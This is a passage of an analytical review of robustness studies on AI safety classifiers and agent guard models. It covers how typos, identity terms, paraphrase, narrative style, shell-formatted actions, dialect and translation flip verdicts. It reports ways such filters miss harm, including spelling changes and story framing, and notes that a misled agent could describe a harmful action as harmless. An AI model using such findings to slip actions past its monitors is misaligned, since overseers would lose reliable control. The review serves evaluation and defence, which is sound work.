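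This analysis can't show whether capitals or plurals affected the verdicts. Taylor and colleagues lowercased all prompts before fitting the model. They also report lemmatizing the words, which should have merged singulars with plurals, but "cops" and "knives" appear in the results, so the lemmatizing was evidently incomplete. "Cop" and "cops" are both associated with rejection, but they come from different prompts with different surrounding words, so this is weak evidence that the plural made no difference.

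### Identity terms

Learned classifiers can also react to single words, and researchers have studied this most closely for words that name social groups. Classifiers often flagged harmless statements such as "I'm gay" because such words appear frequently in the hostile online comments that become training data. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2024) traces this finding to earlier work, including a 2018 paper by Dixon and colleagues.

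If a word appears in 2% of the harmful comments in the training data and 0.25% of the benign ones, a simple classifier that treats words as independent will multiply the odds of harm by eight when that word appears. A harmless comment that would otherwise score 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) then scores 0.67 (odds of 2 to 1), and a classifier with a threshold of 0.5 flags it. Neural networks also take context into account, but the same imbalance pushes their scores in the same direction.

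*SS-BERT* (2021) gives some evidence that context did not fully correct for this in BERT. Among comments containing any of 25 identity terms, those the classifier wrongly flagged were less subjective in tone than those it rightly flagged, so it penalised some people who mentioned a group factually. Comments without identity terms showed no such consistent difference.

Proebsting and colleagues tested whether the problem persists in services that developers use to moderate generative AI. They ran seven datasets through five services, including the moderation endpoints of OpenAI and Google Cloud and a hosted version of Llama Guard. For each of nine identity groups, they divided the false-positive rate on text related to the group by the rate on the whole dataset. A ratio of 2 means a service wrongly flags text about that group twice as often as text in general. The services were more likely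 to suppress text about every group except straight people and Christians, though results varied slightly between services. Content related to disability tended to trigger the self-harm category, while content about non-Christian religions tended to trigger the hate category.

These ratios don't isolate the effect of the identity word. A film plot about a disabled character may also mention injury or despair, and a classifier could be reacting to that. The ratio also doesn't show the size of the problem, since it is 2 whether the two rates are 2% and 1% or 40% and 20%. The services did better on text like that produced by generative AI than on short user comments, possibly because longer passages give them more context.

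### Slurs on Twitch

*Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (Shukla, Chong and colleagues, 2025) came closer to isolating single words. It audited AutoMod, the machine learning tool that the streaming platform Twitch uses to hold back unwanted chat messages. The researchers set up private streams and sent AutoMod more than 107,000 comments from four hate speech datasets. At its strictest setting, it caught only 22% of the hateful comments. It caught 6% and 7% on the two datasets of implicit hate, which relies on stereotypes and insinuation.

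The researchers suspected that AutoMod was looking for offensive words. They took 110 hateful messages that it had missed, checked that none contained a slur, and replaced the name of the group in each with a slur for the same group. AutoMod then blocked all 110. The slurs made the messages more offensive and slightly changed their meaning, but the messages were already hateful, so AutoMod should have blocked the originals too.

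To test for the opposite error, they had GPT-4o write statements that used 20 sensitive phrases, none of them slurs, in educational or empowering ways, which Twitch's guidelines allow when the intent is clear. AutoMod flagged 89.5% of these statements at a moderate setting and 98.5% at the strictest. In a third test, they made small changes to the spelling, spacing or punctuation of 50 sensitive phrases. The share that AutoMod caught fell from 100% to as little as 4%, depending on the type of change, although it still caught most altered versions of some very common slurs.

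Together, the three tests suggest that the system behaves much like a word list, though Twitch describes it as machine learning, and part of it may be a word list. Some messages vanished before they reached AutoMod, and because most of these contained specific slurs, Shukla and colleagues suspect that Twitch runs a separate blocklist first. It accounted for about 55% of the hateful messages about sex, sexuality and gender. An outside tester can't always tell which component blocked a message, so the audit is better evidence about Twitch's moderation as a whole than about what its machine-learning model has learned.

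Shukla and colleagues note that their results closely match those of Hartmann and colleagues, who found that commercial moderation services often relied on group names, such as "black", to reach a verdict.

### Singular against plural

None of these studies compares a singular with its plural in otherwise identical sentences. Researchers often test classifiers with templates, which are sentences with a gap for the word under study, but the templates tend to fix the grammatical number. *Towards Procedural Fairness* (2022), for example, measured how sensitive a toxicity classifier was to positive and negative words in sentences of the form "[group] are [adjective]", where the subject is always plural. There is therefore very little direct evidence on the effect of using a plural instead of a singular, or a noun instead of an adjective.

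As with capitals, the singular and plural of a word may reach the model as different tokens, which could change the score. Training data could also make plurals look more suspicious, because hostile generalisations usually put the group in the plural, while people describing themselves or a friend use the singular or an adjective. A classifier trained on such comments might learn to weight "immigrants" more heavily than "immigrant". But large language models see both forms of common nouns very often and in similar contexts, which should bring the scores closer together. Nobody seems to have measured which effect is stronger in a safety classifier.

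Changing a noun to an adjective is harder to test cleanly because the choice can express an attitude. Many people find "the disabled" less respectful than "disabled people", so a classifier that scores the first a little higher may be responding to a real difference in tone. But neither phrase is hateful, and neither should change the verdict on a harmless sentence.

### When a plural changes the meaning

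Changing a singular to a plural sometimes changes the correct label. "My Norwegian neighbour is lazy" insults one person, while "Norwegians are lazy" is a claim about a nationality. The rating instructions in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), a study of how raters' identities affect their judgements, define identity-based negativity as a comment against a group of people, whereas an insult can be aimed at a person or a group. Under those definitions, the sentence about the neighbour is only an insult, while the one about Norwegians is both an insult and identity-based negativity.

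Other policies also count attacks on individuals as hate. AWS's *Block harmful words and conversations with content filters* defines hate as content that attacks "a person or group" on the basis of an identity. Under that policy, an attack on someone for being Norwegian would count as hate even if it targets only one person.

The plural ending alone doesn't turn a person into a group in this sense. "My Norwegian neighbours are lazy" is still about a few particular people. It becomes a generalisation when the speaker drops "my", so that the plural noun refers to everyone it describes. To test whether number affects a classifier, a tester should therefore use sentences where number makes no difference under the policy, such as asking how to remove "a wasp nest" or "several wasp nests". Under a policy that bans only attacks on groups, changing "my Norwegian neighbour" to "Norwegians" should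 change the verdict, and a classifier that gave both sentences the same label would be making a mistake.

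## Rewording, writing style and the format of actions

A typo or a plural ending changes only a few tokens, but a paraphrase can change nearly all of them and is more likely to alter the meaning. The reliability of a paraphrase test therefore depends on how well the study checks that the correct label stayed the same. The checks in the studies below range from asking a small language model to running a program that converts each rewritten item back into the original.

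### Paraphrases of a model's answers

Pinneri and Louizos measured the flip rates by score band given earlier on six open guard models, which they tested as output classifiers. A small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset built around implicit hate speech, and then wrote several paraphrases of each answer. For each model, the table shows the percentage of answers with at least one flip, grouped by the original answer's score, where 1 means safe. The last column comes from a second test, in which the paraphrases imitated Shakespeare, legal documents, melodrama or pirates.

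| Guard model | Confidently unsafe (0.25 or below) | In between | Confidently safe (0.75 or above) | Confidently safe, unusual styles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 13.3 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 6.5 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 49.4 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 18.9 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 11.5 |
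| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 9.7 |

Llama Guard 3 8B changed its verdict on half of the answers it had confidently labelled unsafe, but on only one in 400 of those it had confidently labelled safe. The other five models showed the same imbalance. Larger models were not consistently more stable. In the Granite family, the larger model changed its verdict less often on answers in the middle band but more often on confidently unsafe ones.

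The round percentages in the first column already suggested that few answers scored that low, and the less round ones fit small groups too. The paper gives no counts, but 5 flips among 14 answers would give 35.71%, and 17 among 32 would give 53.12%. Larger groups could produce the same figures, so this is only a guess. At the other end, a rate of 0.06% requires more than 1,500 answers even if only one flipped. If a group did hold 14 answers, 5 flips would be compatible with a true rate from about 13% to 65%, so the differences between models in the first column may mean very little.

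The paper also reports an average flip rate for each model, which is 44.5% for Llama Guard 3 8B. This average weights the three bands equally, so a handful of low-scoring answers counts as much as the much larger safe group. The share of all answers that flipped was probably far lower.

The counting method also raises the rates, because one changed verdict in a set of paraphrases is enough for the whole set to count. This is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses, but it overstates how often a single rewording changes the verdict.

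A more serious problem is that Qwen also judged which of its own paraphrases had kept the meaning. Pinneri and Louizos tested its judgement on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Of the pairs it accepted as equivalent, people had rated only 64% as very similar. Counting only the pairs it accepted most confidently raised this to 92%, but missed more than nine in ten of the genuine matches.

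The 64% figure probably understates how well the filter worked. Only about a quarter of the pairs in that test were true matches, while most sentences written as paraphrases presumably do match the original. If 80% of the candidates were true paraphrases, the same error rates imply that about 96% of those that passed would be too. Even then, an answer with ten paraphrases would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one whose meaning had changed.

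Such changes could explain part of the imbalance between safe and unsafe answers. A harmless sentence usually stays harmless when a paraphrase is slightly off, but a hostile one can easily become milder. One of the paper's examples says that people with mental disabilities should be kept away from society. The paraphrase recommends separating them "for their own protection", and Llama Guard 3 8B's safety score rose from 0.26 to 0.87. Both versions are objectionable, but the second adds a justification. A paraphrase can also be harsher than the original. A stiff sentence about people having to return to "their respective national jurisdictions" became "They should go back to their own country", a familiar taunt, and the score fell from 0.50 to 0.02.

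Two small sets of paraphrases, which people wrote and checked by hand, provide cleaner evidence. One contains different ways of declining to answer, including the two refusals mentioned earlier that scored 0.98 and 0.41. The researchers placed each refusal after many prompts. Llama Guard 3 8B gave "I am sorry, I cannot assist with that" an average score of 0.98, almost the same as the 0.999 it gave a longer refusal. But after at least one prompt, the two scores differed by 0.96, so the model must have rated one refusal almost certainly safe and the other almost certainly unsafe. Such large differences were evidently rare, since they barely affected the average, and no error by Qwen can explain them.

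The other set contains ways of agreeing with the user. Whether agreement is safe depends on what the user said, so the researchers kept only the cases where the original wording scored as safe. Rewording the agreement still lowered the score by as much as 0.93.

Classifiers can also reject harmless prompts that have been paraphrased. Punjabi, in *Auditing LLM Jailbreak Detectors as Hypothesis Tests*, paraphrased 150 harmless prompts from two collections designed to catch classifiers that block too much. Five classifiers, including Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's moderation service, rejected between 5% and 92% of the paraphrases at their default thresholds. These false-positive rates include prompts that a classifier would have rejected in any wording, and the prompts are harder than ordinary traffic. The rates still show how much a harmless user's risk of being blocked depends on the classifier.

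### Answers retold in another style

The last column of the table above suggests that changing the style of a text flips more verdicts than ordinary paraphrasing does. Granite Guardian 2B switched from safe to unsafe on fewer than 1% of the answers it had confidently rated safe when Qwen reworded them normally, but on almost half when Qwen used a Shakespearean, legalistic, melodramatic or pirate style. However, few people write in such exaggerated styles, and a small model has more opportunity to change the meaning when it rewords text in them.

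*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used more ordinary styles and a better check that rewriting an answer had not changed whether it was harmful. The researchers tested four open classifiers called judges, which decide whether a model's answer to a harmful request is itself harmful, on 100 answers that people had already labelled, half of them harmful. A language model rewrote every answer as a list of bullet points, as a news report and as a story, with instructions to keep the same information and keywords. People who did not know the original labels then labelled the new versions. Their labels matched the original ones for every bullet-point and story version, and for 99% of the news versions.

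| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Bullet points | News | Story | Safe answers flagged: original → story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% | 22% → 14% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% | 10% → 4% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% | 12% → 18% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% | 12% → 6% |

The story style raised the false-negative rate of HarmBench's classifier by 0.24, the largest change in the experiment. The classifier missed 12 more of the 50 harmful answers, which is unlikely to be chance. ShieldGemma missed 10 more, which is nearly as convincing, while WildGuard missed only 5 more, which is weaker evidence. Bullet points improved the accuracy of all four judges, but by only one or two answers out of 100, so it is safest to assume they made no difference.

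Three of the judges missed more harmful stories and also flagged fewer harmless ones. The narrative style seems to have pushed their scores towards safe regardless of content. Llama Guard 3 8B moved slightly in the opposite direction, so operators can't assume that a style makes every classifier more lenient.

Llama Guard 3 8B looks steady here, although it flipped on half of the answers it had confidently rated unsafe in the paraphrase test. The two results are compatible because the tests differed. Eiras and colleagues used one rewrite per style and report net error rates, in which a new miss and a new catch cancel out. Pinneri and Louizos counted an answer as flipped if any of several paraphrases changed the verdict. The answers they tested also came from prompts about implicit hate, and these are harder to classify than answers to openly harmful requests.

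Some newer judges are less sensitive to tone. In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that changing only the tone flipped about 2% of correct verdicts in two judges, GPT-4o-mini and Llama Guard 4, and at most 0.6% in the other language models they tested.

### One action written in several formats

AI agents act by calling tools, which are programs that send an email, move money or book a room. Some operators place a guard model between the agent and its tools to approve or block each action. Researchers usually test guard models on actions that list the tool's name and inputs in JSON, a standard data format. Many coding agents instead put the action inside a line of code or a command for the shell, the program that runs typed commands.

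Demirkiran and Ernstberger (2026), in *TOOLROSETTA*, tested whether guards give the same verdict when only this format changes. A hotel booking illustrates the four forms they used:

| Form | How the action appears |
|---|---|
| JSON | Tool: `reserve_hotel`; input: `{"hotel": "Riverside Inn"}` |
| Python | Tool: `execute_python`; code: `reserve_hotel(hotel='Riverside Inn')` |
| Shell | Tool: `execute_bash`; command: `reserve_hotel --hotel 'Riverside Inn'` |
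| Prose | I will now reserve a room at "Riverside Inn". |

The actions come from TS-Bench, a benchmark that Mou, Xue and colleagues built from the logs of AI agents for their paper *ToolSafe* (2026). They labelled each step safe, controversial or unsafe. Demirkiran and Ernstberger counted the controversial steps as unsafe. Their main test used 1,220 steps from AgentDojo, in which attackers hide instructions in material the agent reads, and 718 from AgentHarm, in which many users ask for something harmful.

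A program produced the Python and shell versions, then converted each one back and compared the tool and its inputs with the original. The program could handle the format of 6,764 of the benchmark's 7,182 steps, and all of those passed. The correct label can't have changed, because the action is the same. This is a much stronger guarantee than having any language model judge whether a paraphrase keeps the original meaning.

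The prose versions needed a looser check. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote the sentences, and two other language models tried to recover the original action from them. If either failed, another model reviewed the sentence, and the researchers accepted its review without reading the sentence themselves.

The test included two placebo changes. One added a trailing space. The other left the action alone but added the Python tool to the agent's list of available tools, since the Python version of each action requires it. The researchers subtracted the flip rate under this second placebo from the flip rates for the Python and shell forms. For example, TS-Guard, the guard that Mou and colleagues trained, changed its verdict on 19.4% of AgentDojo steps in shell form and 3.8% under the placebo, leaving 15.6 percentage points for the format itself.

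ShieldAgent, another guard, changed only 0.1% of its AgentDojo verdicts when the researchers added a space, but about 4% when they added an unused tool to the list. Without this second placebo, those flips would have looked like an effect of the shell format.

### Which guards changed their verdicts

The paper reports eleven sets of results from ten models, because Gemini 3.8 Flash was also tested with the user's request hidden. Five are specialised guards for agents, and the other five are general-purpose language models given instructions for judging safety. The table shows the AgentDojo results, with changes in percentage points.

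| Guard | False positives in JSON | Change in Python | Change in shell | Change in harmful actions caught, shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safiron | 16% | +5.1 | +47.1 | +34.9 |
| AgentDoG | 63% | +18.7 | +29.8 | 0.0 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% | +13.4 | +26.8 | +6.2 |
| TS-Guard | 8% | +5.3 | +21.2 | +6.6 |
| StepGuard | 4% | +0.9 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8% | 0.0 | +2.5 | +0.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 28% | +0.8 | +1.5 | +1.7 |
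| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 34% | +0.6 | +1.2 | +0.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 35% | −0.7 | −0.8 | 0.0 |

Four of the five specialised guards blocked many more benign actions in shell form than in JSON. TS-Guard newly blocked 196 of 868, and AgentDoG blocked more than nine in ten in total. AgentDoG would make an agent that works through the shell nearly useless, and an operator who had tested only JSON would underestimate the problem.

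Gemini changed none of its AgentDojo verdicts in Python or shell form. On AgentHarm, its false-positive rate rose by 3.4 points in shell form, the largest change in any error rate for the two models the paper classes as frontier, Gemini and Claude. Nemotron's false-positive rate on AgentHarm fell by 5.8 points in shell form, while the share of harmful actions it caught barely changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger describe this as becoming more permissive, but on these figures it was also an improvement.

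TS-Guard's shift was even larger on data resembling its training data, part of which came from ASB, a set of simulated attacks on agents. On other ASB steps, the shell form raised its false-positive rate by 37.8 points, so familiarity with a type of task evidently did not prevent errors when the format was new. The move away from JSON does not explain the shift alone, because prose is not JSON either, and on AgentDojo it flipped only 2.2% of TS-Guard's verdicts beyond the placebo rate, compared with 15.6% for the shell form.

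Demirkiran and Ernstberger argue that TS-Guard became worse at telling safe actions from unsafe ones, rather than just more cautious. They point to its balanced accuracy on AgentDojo (the average of the share of harmful actions caught and the share of benign ones allowed), which fell from 0.903 to 0.829. But a lower threshold for flagging actions could also reduce balanced accuracy, and it would lead TS-Guard to catch more harmful actions, as it did in shell form. Separating the two explanations would require comparing the full range of scores in both formats.

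The results for three of the specialised guards, AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron, need more caution. They judge whole plans or histories, so the researchers had to adapt them to judge single actions, and they performed poorly even in JSON. Safiron caught only 31% of the harmful AgentDojo actions. Their shifts show that they are unstable in this role, but they may be more stable in the role their developers intended. Of the specialised guards, only TS-Guard and StepGuard were designed to judge single actions, and only one of the two shifted.

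### Why StepGuard stayed steady

StepGuard comes from some of the same researchers as TS-Guard and also learned from actions in JSON, so its steadiness is hard to explain by familiarity with code. Size doesn't explain it either, since StepGuard and AgentDoG both have 4 billion parameters. The input format doesn't seem to explain it, since the three guards with the largest shifts also receive the tool and its inputs as separate items instead of reading the agent's raw text.

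Its training data may be the reason. *StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that generates an agent's history up to a risky step and then continues it in several ways. In one version the agent takes the unsafe action, and in others it refuses, or recognises the risk and finishes the task safely. Because the versions share the same history, a guard can't tell them apart by context and has to learn from the action itself. The program also generates harmless tasks that use the same tools, which makes the guard less likely to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

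A guard trained this way should be less likely to flag an action just because it goes through a shell. A second training stage also gave more weight to whichever kind of action, safe or unsafe, the guard misclassified more often, which could have limited false alarms in any format. Zheng and colleagues did not test changes of format, and Demirkiran and Ernstberger say five guards are too few to show which property matters.

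Calling StepGuard "steady" also needs some qualification. On AgentHarm, it changed 10.5% of its verdicts when the actions were in shell form. The placebo, which adds one unused tool to the list, accounted for 6.9 of those percentage points. StepGuard's error rates hardly moved because flips in the two directions nearly cancelled out.

### The agent's stated reasons

Before each action, the agents in TS-Bench explain in a sentence or two what they are about to do. Demirkiran and Ernstberger also tested the guards with this explanation removed and the action left in JSON, which shows how much each guard relies on the explanation. Unlike a change of format, removing the explanation takes away information, so a changed verdict is not necessarily a mistake.

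The effects differed in size and direction. On AgentDojo, StepGuard's flips stayed at the placebo rate, while AgentDoG's exceeded the placebo rate by 12.5 percentage points and it blocked more benign actions. Llama 4 Maverick and Nemotron also blocked more. Claude's false-positive rate fell by 3.2 points, and it caught almost the same share of harmful actions. The paper attributes this to the agent's explanations in AgentDojo, which often repeat the attacker's hidden instruction. Claude may have been blocking some harmless actions because of those explanations.

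On AgentHarm, removing the explanation lowered the share of harmful actions Gemini caught by 4.4 points when it also could not see the user's request, but not at all when it could see the request. Presumably Gemini could work out an action's purpose from either the request or the explanation, but needed at least one. The margin of error is wide, from 0.9 to 8.4 points, and the comparison covered only Gemini, so it can't explain why AgentDoG or TS-Guard changed their verdicts.

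A guard that relies on the explanation is vulnerable because the supervised agent writes that explanation. If the agent has misunderstood its task, or an attacker has misled it, it could describe a harmful action as harmless.

### How far the format results apply

Real agents write messier code than this test contains. Each Python or shell version holds exactly one tool call in a tidy style, whereas an agent might combine several commands, use variables or hide the important step inside a longer script. Such code is harder to judge, so Gemini and Claude may not be as steady on it. The problem is also easy to fix in this test because the code is so simple that a short program can convert each action back to JSON before the guard judges it.

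The researchers ran each guard only once per condition, and the general-purpose models accessed over the internet do not always return the same verdict for the same text. They left out the format results for GLM 5.2 and gpt-oss-120b, the two models whose verdicts varied most at random, so the group of steady general-purpose models excludes them. Neither problem undermines the main result for the specialised guards, whose shifts are several times larger than their placebo rates.

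### Why high benchmark accuracy did not predict stability

TS-Guard was the most accurate guard in Mou and colleagues' own tests, with 95% accuracy on ASB and 92% on AgentDojo. In JSON, its balanced accuracy on AgentDojo was 8 points higher than that of Qwen 3.8 27B, a general-purpose model not specially trained as a guard. In shell form, TS-Guard's balanced accuracy fell to about 0.83, level with Qwen's, which had not improved. Qwen blocked about a third of benign actions in every format, so it was stable but not especially accurate.

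Simple arithmetic shows why a benchmark score can't rule this out. Since exactly one of the two verdicts in a flip is wrong, a guard with an error rate of e₁ in one format and e₂ in another must have a flip rate that satisfies

|e₁ − e₂| ≤ flip rate ≤ e₁ + e₂.

TS-Guard was wrong on about 9% of AgentDojo steps in JSON and about 22% in shell form, so its verdict had to change between the two forms on 13% to 31% of steps. The measured flip rate, before subtracting the placebo, was 19.4%. A benchmark that contains only JSON measures the error rate on JSON but not on the shell form. High accuracy on one form guarantees stable verdicts only if the guard is also accurate on the other.

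Accurate classifiers can still be stable. In *Know Thy Judge*, the two most accurate judges on the original answers, WildGuard and Llama Guard 3 8B, each lost only 2 points of accuracy on stories, while the two less accurate judges lost 7 and 8. The pattern is weak because it rests on four judges and 100 answers, and TS-Guard is a clear exception.

The general-purpose models were probably trained on far more code than the specialised guards, which may be why the format affected them less. Consistent with this, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *TraceSafe* that guards' accuracy on sequences of tool calls correlated more strongly with their skill at handling structured data than with their resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. They did not change the format of any action, so their result is only a correlation. StepGuard also shows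 that a small specialised guard can give consistent verdicts.

Even classifiers that change their verdicts at similar rates can do so on different items. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) kept the content fixed and reworded the policy that the judge applies. Between 2.9% and 7.4% of items switched between pass and fail, depending on the judge. Of the items that switched for either of two judges, fewer than a fifth switched for both. Wordings that change one classifier's verdicts are therefore a poor guide to the wordings that change another's.

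## The same request in another language or dialect

Translating a request changes all its words, and often its script, but normally not whether it is harmful. Rewriting it in a dialect changes less, because many of the words stay the same, but the dialect's grammar, spelling and vocabulary may still be rare in a classifier's training data.

### Why the verdict changes

The most obvious cause is a lack of training data. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) points out that a guard can score well in English and much worse in other languages because it was never trained to tell safe from unsafe text in them. In *BanglaShield*, Kabir, Tariquzzaman and colleagues (2026) show how large the effect can be within one language. Bangla has its own script, but many people type it in Latin letters. A small text encoder trained on prompts in Bangla script had a macro F1 over four levels of severity of 87.2 on new prompts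 in that script, but 39.4 on the same prompts in Latin letters. An encoder trained only on Latin letters scored 80.2 on Latin letters and 44.7 on Bangla script.

Words in less common languages also tend to split into more tokens, for the same reason that "ACKNOWLEDGEMENT" does. In *CREST*, Bansal and Mishra (2025) attribute their classifier's weak results in Icelandic, whose words take many different endings, to this splitting. This is plausible, but they give no token counts, and the smaller version of their classifier did slightly worse in Thai than in Icelandic.

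A classifier may also rank requests correctly in a new language while giving all of them lower scores. Harmful requests then score below the threshold the operator chose for English.

Some apparent verdict changes come from errors in translating the test prompts. Researchers rarely have native speakers to write thousands of prompts, so they rely on machine translation, which can remove the harm from a request or turn it into nonsense. For *UbuntuGuard*, Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues (2026) used Google Translate to put safety policies and conversations into African languages, then had a language model rate the translations. The policy translations had average ratings of 93% in Swahili, 43% in Igbo and 0% in Tumbuka, which the researchers dropped.

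Finally, a correct translation may not carry the same connotations. A phrase that is an insult in one country can be innocent in another, and laws differ too, so a changed verdict is not brittleness where the correct label differs between places. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BabelSafe*, argue that translated tests lose local meanings, and they wrote theirs directly in each language from 17 sets of national or regional AI rules. OpenAI's moderation service caught only 1% of the simplest rule-breaking queries in that test. Much of this is probably a difference of policy, since there is no reason for a general moderation service to enforce every rule in a country's AI law.

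### Five dialects and three filters

The most detailed study of dialect, *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026), examines filters for image prompts. It used 4,616 prompts in standard American English: 2,216 harmful ones from the T2I-RiskyPrompt benchmark and 2,400 benign ones from captions of everyday photographs. GPT-5.4 rewrote each prompt in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, producing 23,080 versions. The researchers dropped any harmful prompt that GPT-5.4 refused to rewrite in even one dialect, so every dialect has the same prompts.

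They tested three filters. NSFW-T is a small text encoder with a threshold of 0.5. LatentGuard is an embedding-similarity filter that compares a prompt with a stored list of harmful concepts. OpenAI's moderation endpoint is a commercial service that scores text in several categories of harm. The table's top row gives percentages for standard American English, and the other rows give changes from it in percentage points.

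| English | NSFW-T: harmful caught | NSFW-T: benign flagged | LatentGuard: harmful caught | LatentGuard: benign flagged | OpenAI: harmful caught | OpenAI: benign flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.62% | 15.58% | 37.27% | 3.79% | 30.01% | 0.21% |
| African American | +16.47 | +16.79 | +15.12 | +4.29 | −3.11 | −0.12 |
| Chicano | +4.51 | +28.17 | +7.90 | −0.96 | −1.85 | 0.00 |
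| Singaporean | +2.44 | +5.71 | +4.65 | +4.83 | −1.49 | +0.04 |
| Indian | −2.21 | +0.12 | −2.71 | −2.50 | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Jamaican | +1.62 | −7.54 | +4.42 | +2.67 | −4.60 | −0.04 |

NSFW-T flagged 374 of the 2,400 benign prompts in standard English and 1,050 in Chicano English, so at least 676 verdicts changed. One benign prompt describes a black-and-white photograph of an unmade bed with a laptop on it. Its score rose from 0.07 to 0.69 in the African American English version, which described the laptop as "sittin' on them wrinkled sheets".

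The results in the table are more mixed than the overall "dialect penalty" that Kim and colleagues describe. NSFW-T was more accurate on Jamaican English than on standard English, since it caught slightly more harmful prompts and flagged about half as many benign ones. LatentGuard flagged more harmful prompts in dialect, which Kim and colleagues call over-flagging. Flagging a harmful prompt is correct, so the higher figures mean better detection, although false alarms also rose in three of the dialects.

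Balanced accuracy helps to separate a shift in a filter's threshold from a loss of its ability to tell harmful text from benign text. For NSFW-T, it was 78.0% in standard English and 77.9% in African American English. The filter distinguished harmful from benign text about as well in both, and the dialect acted like a lower threshold. In Chicano English, balanced accuracy fell to 66.2%, so the filter became worse at making the distinction.

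OpenAI's endpoint erred in the other direction. In Jamaican English it caught 25.4% of the harmful prompts instead of 30.0%, a loss of about one in seven detections. Both rates are low partly because more than a third of the "harmful" prompts show cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, which a service looking for violence or sexual content might rightly ignore. That policy doesn't explain the drop, because it applied to both versions.

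### Checking the translations

Kim and colleagues checked whether GPT-5.4 had made the prompts more or less harmful when it rewrote them, which could have justified the filters' changed verdicts. They used a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to translate the 23,080 dialect prompts back into standard English (it refused 13) and compared the translations with the originals.

OpenAI's endpoint gave the original and the back-translation the same verdict in 98.9% of pairs. Claude Opus 4.8 rated how harmful the resulting image would be on a five-point scale, and its two ratings matched in 94.9% of pairs and were one point apart in nearly all the rest. A third model judged that the content was the same in 98.5% of pairs. The weakest result was for benign Chicano prompts, where the third model judged the content to be the same in 93.2% of pairs. Even if the meaning had changed in the other 6.8%, that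 would explain at most 6.8 points of the 28-point rise in false alarms.

The researchers regard the round trip as a conservative test, because errors from two translations add up. But a good translator can also hide an error by correctly guessing what an odd phrase was supposed to mean. The check also can't show that anyone speaks or writes this way, and no native speakers reviewed the prompts. Some versions add slang. In one, a skateboarder's "dynamic jump trick" became "a sick jump trick and stuff". A filter might react to that casual tone in any dialect.

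### The typo control

Perhaps the filters would react to any unfamiliar text. To test this, Kim and colleagues made a third version of each prompt, in standard English with random typos. They matched the number of typos to the dialect version as follows:

1. They computed embeddings of the standard prompt and the dialect prompt with CLIP, a model that represents text and images in the same space, and measured the similarity between the two.
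2. They added typos to the standard prompt and measured its similarity to the clean version.
3. They raised or lowered the number of typos, halving the range each time, until the two similarities differed by no more than 0.005 or the search reached its limit.
4. They repeated this with five sets of random typos and averaged the verdict rates.

The typos shift the embedding as much as the dialect does, so subtracting their effect from the dialect's effect leaves the part that the size of the shift does not explain. The table shows this in percentage points for some of the largest effects and one smaller one.

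| Filter and prompts | Dialect | Typos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSFW-T, benign, Chicano | +28.17 | −0.12 | +28.29 |
| NSFW-T, benign, African American | +16.79 | +0.03 | +16.76 |
| LatentGuard, harmful, African American | +15.12 | −3.64 | +18.75 |
| LatentGuard, benign, African American | +4.29 | +3.09 | +1.20 |
| OpenAI, harmful, African American | −3.11 | −1.16 | −1.96 |
| OpenAI, harmful, Jamaican | −4.60 | −2.79 | −1.81 |

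The typos used as a control barely changed NSFW-T's false-positive rate, so its reaction to Chicano and African American English can't be a general reaction to unusual text.

The results for the other two filters are less clear. Typos alone explain most of LatentGuard's extra false alarms on African American English, and on Jamaican English they caused more false alarms than the dialect did. Typos also explain about 60% of the detections that OpenAI's endpoint lost on Jamaican English.

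The comparison has another weakness on harmful prompts, because a typo can destroy the word that made a filter flag the prompt. In one example, typos changed "grotesque, fleshy" in a description of a monster to "grotgsque, flesy", and NSFW-T's score fell from 0.77 to 0.13. The dialect version kept both words and scored 0.84. Part of the difference therefore comes from the typos damaging words, not from the dialect. Distance measured by CLIP may also not match distance inside each filter, because each filter represents text in its own way.

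Kim and colleagues cite Indian English as evidence that the filters don't penalise unfamiliar grammar in general, because NSFW-T's results for it showed close to zero difference from those for the original prompts. But the Indian versions of the harmful prompts had a similarity of 0.97 to the originals, so there was little for a filter to react to. The benign prompts are better evidence, because their Indian and Singaporean versions were about equally similar to the originals (0.75 and 0.74), yet NSFW-T's false alarms rose by only 0.12 points for Indian English and by 5.71 for Singaporean English. When the researchers trained a similar filter themselves, the size of the gap depended on how much dialect text its training data contained.

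### Bavarian and Egyptian Arabic

Kim and colleagues repeated the test of OpenAI's endpoint in two other languages. It caught 31.9% of the harmful prompts in standard German but only 24.1% in Bavarian, and 27.7% in Modern Standard Arabic but 25.2% in Egyptian Arabic. The false alarm rate stayed below 0.5% throughout. The endpoint did no worse in standard German than in standard American English, so switching from a standard language to a regional one affected it more than switching from English to German.

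This supports only the finding that the endpoint misses more harm in dialect. The other two filters handle only English, so nobody could check whether over-flagging also recurs. A language model again produced the text, in two steps, and the researchers report no typo control for these pairs. Some of the loss in Bavarian could therefore come from a general reaction to unusual spelling, as seems to happen in Jamaican English.

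### When the scores shift and the threshold does not

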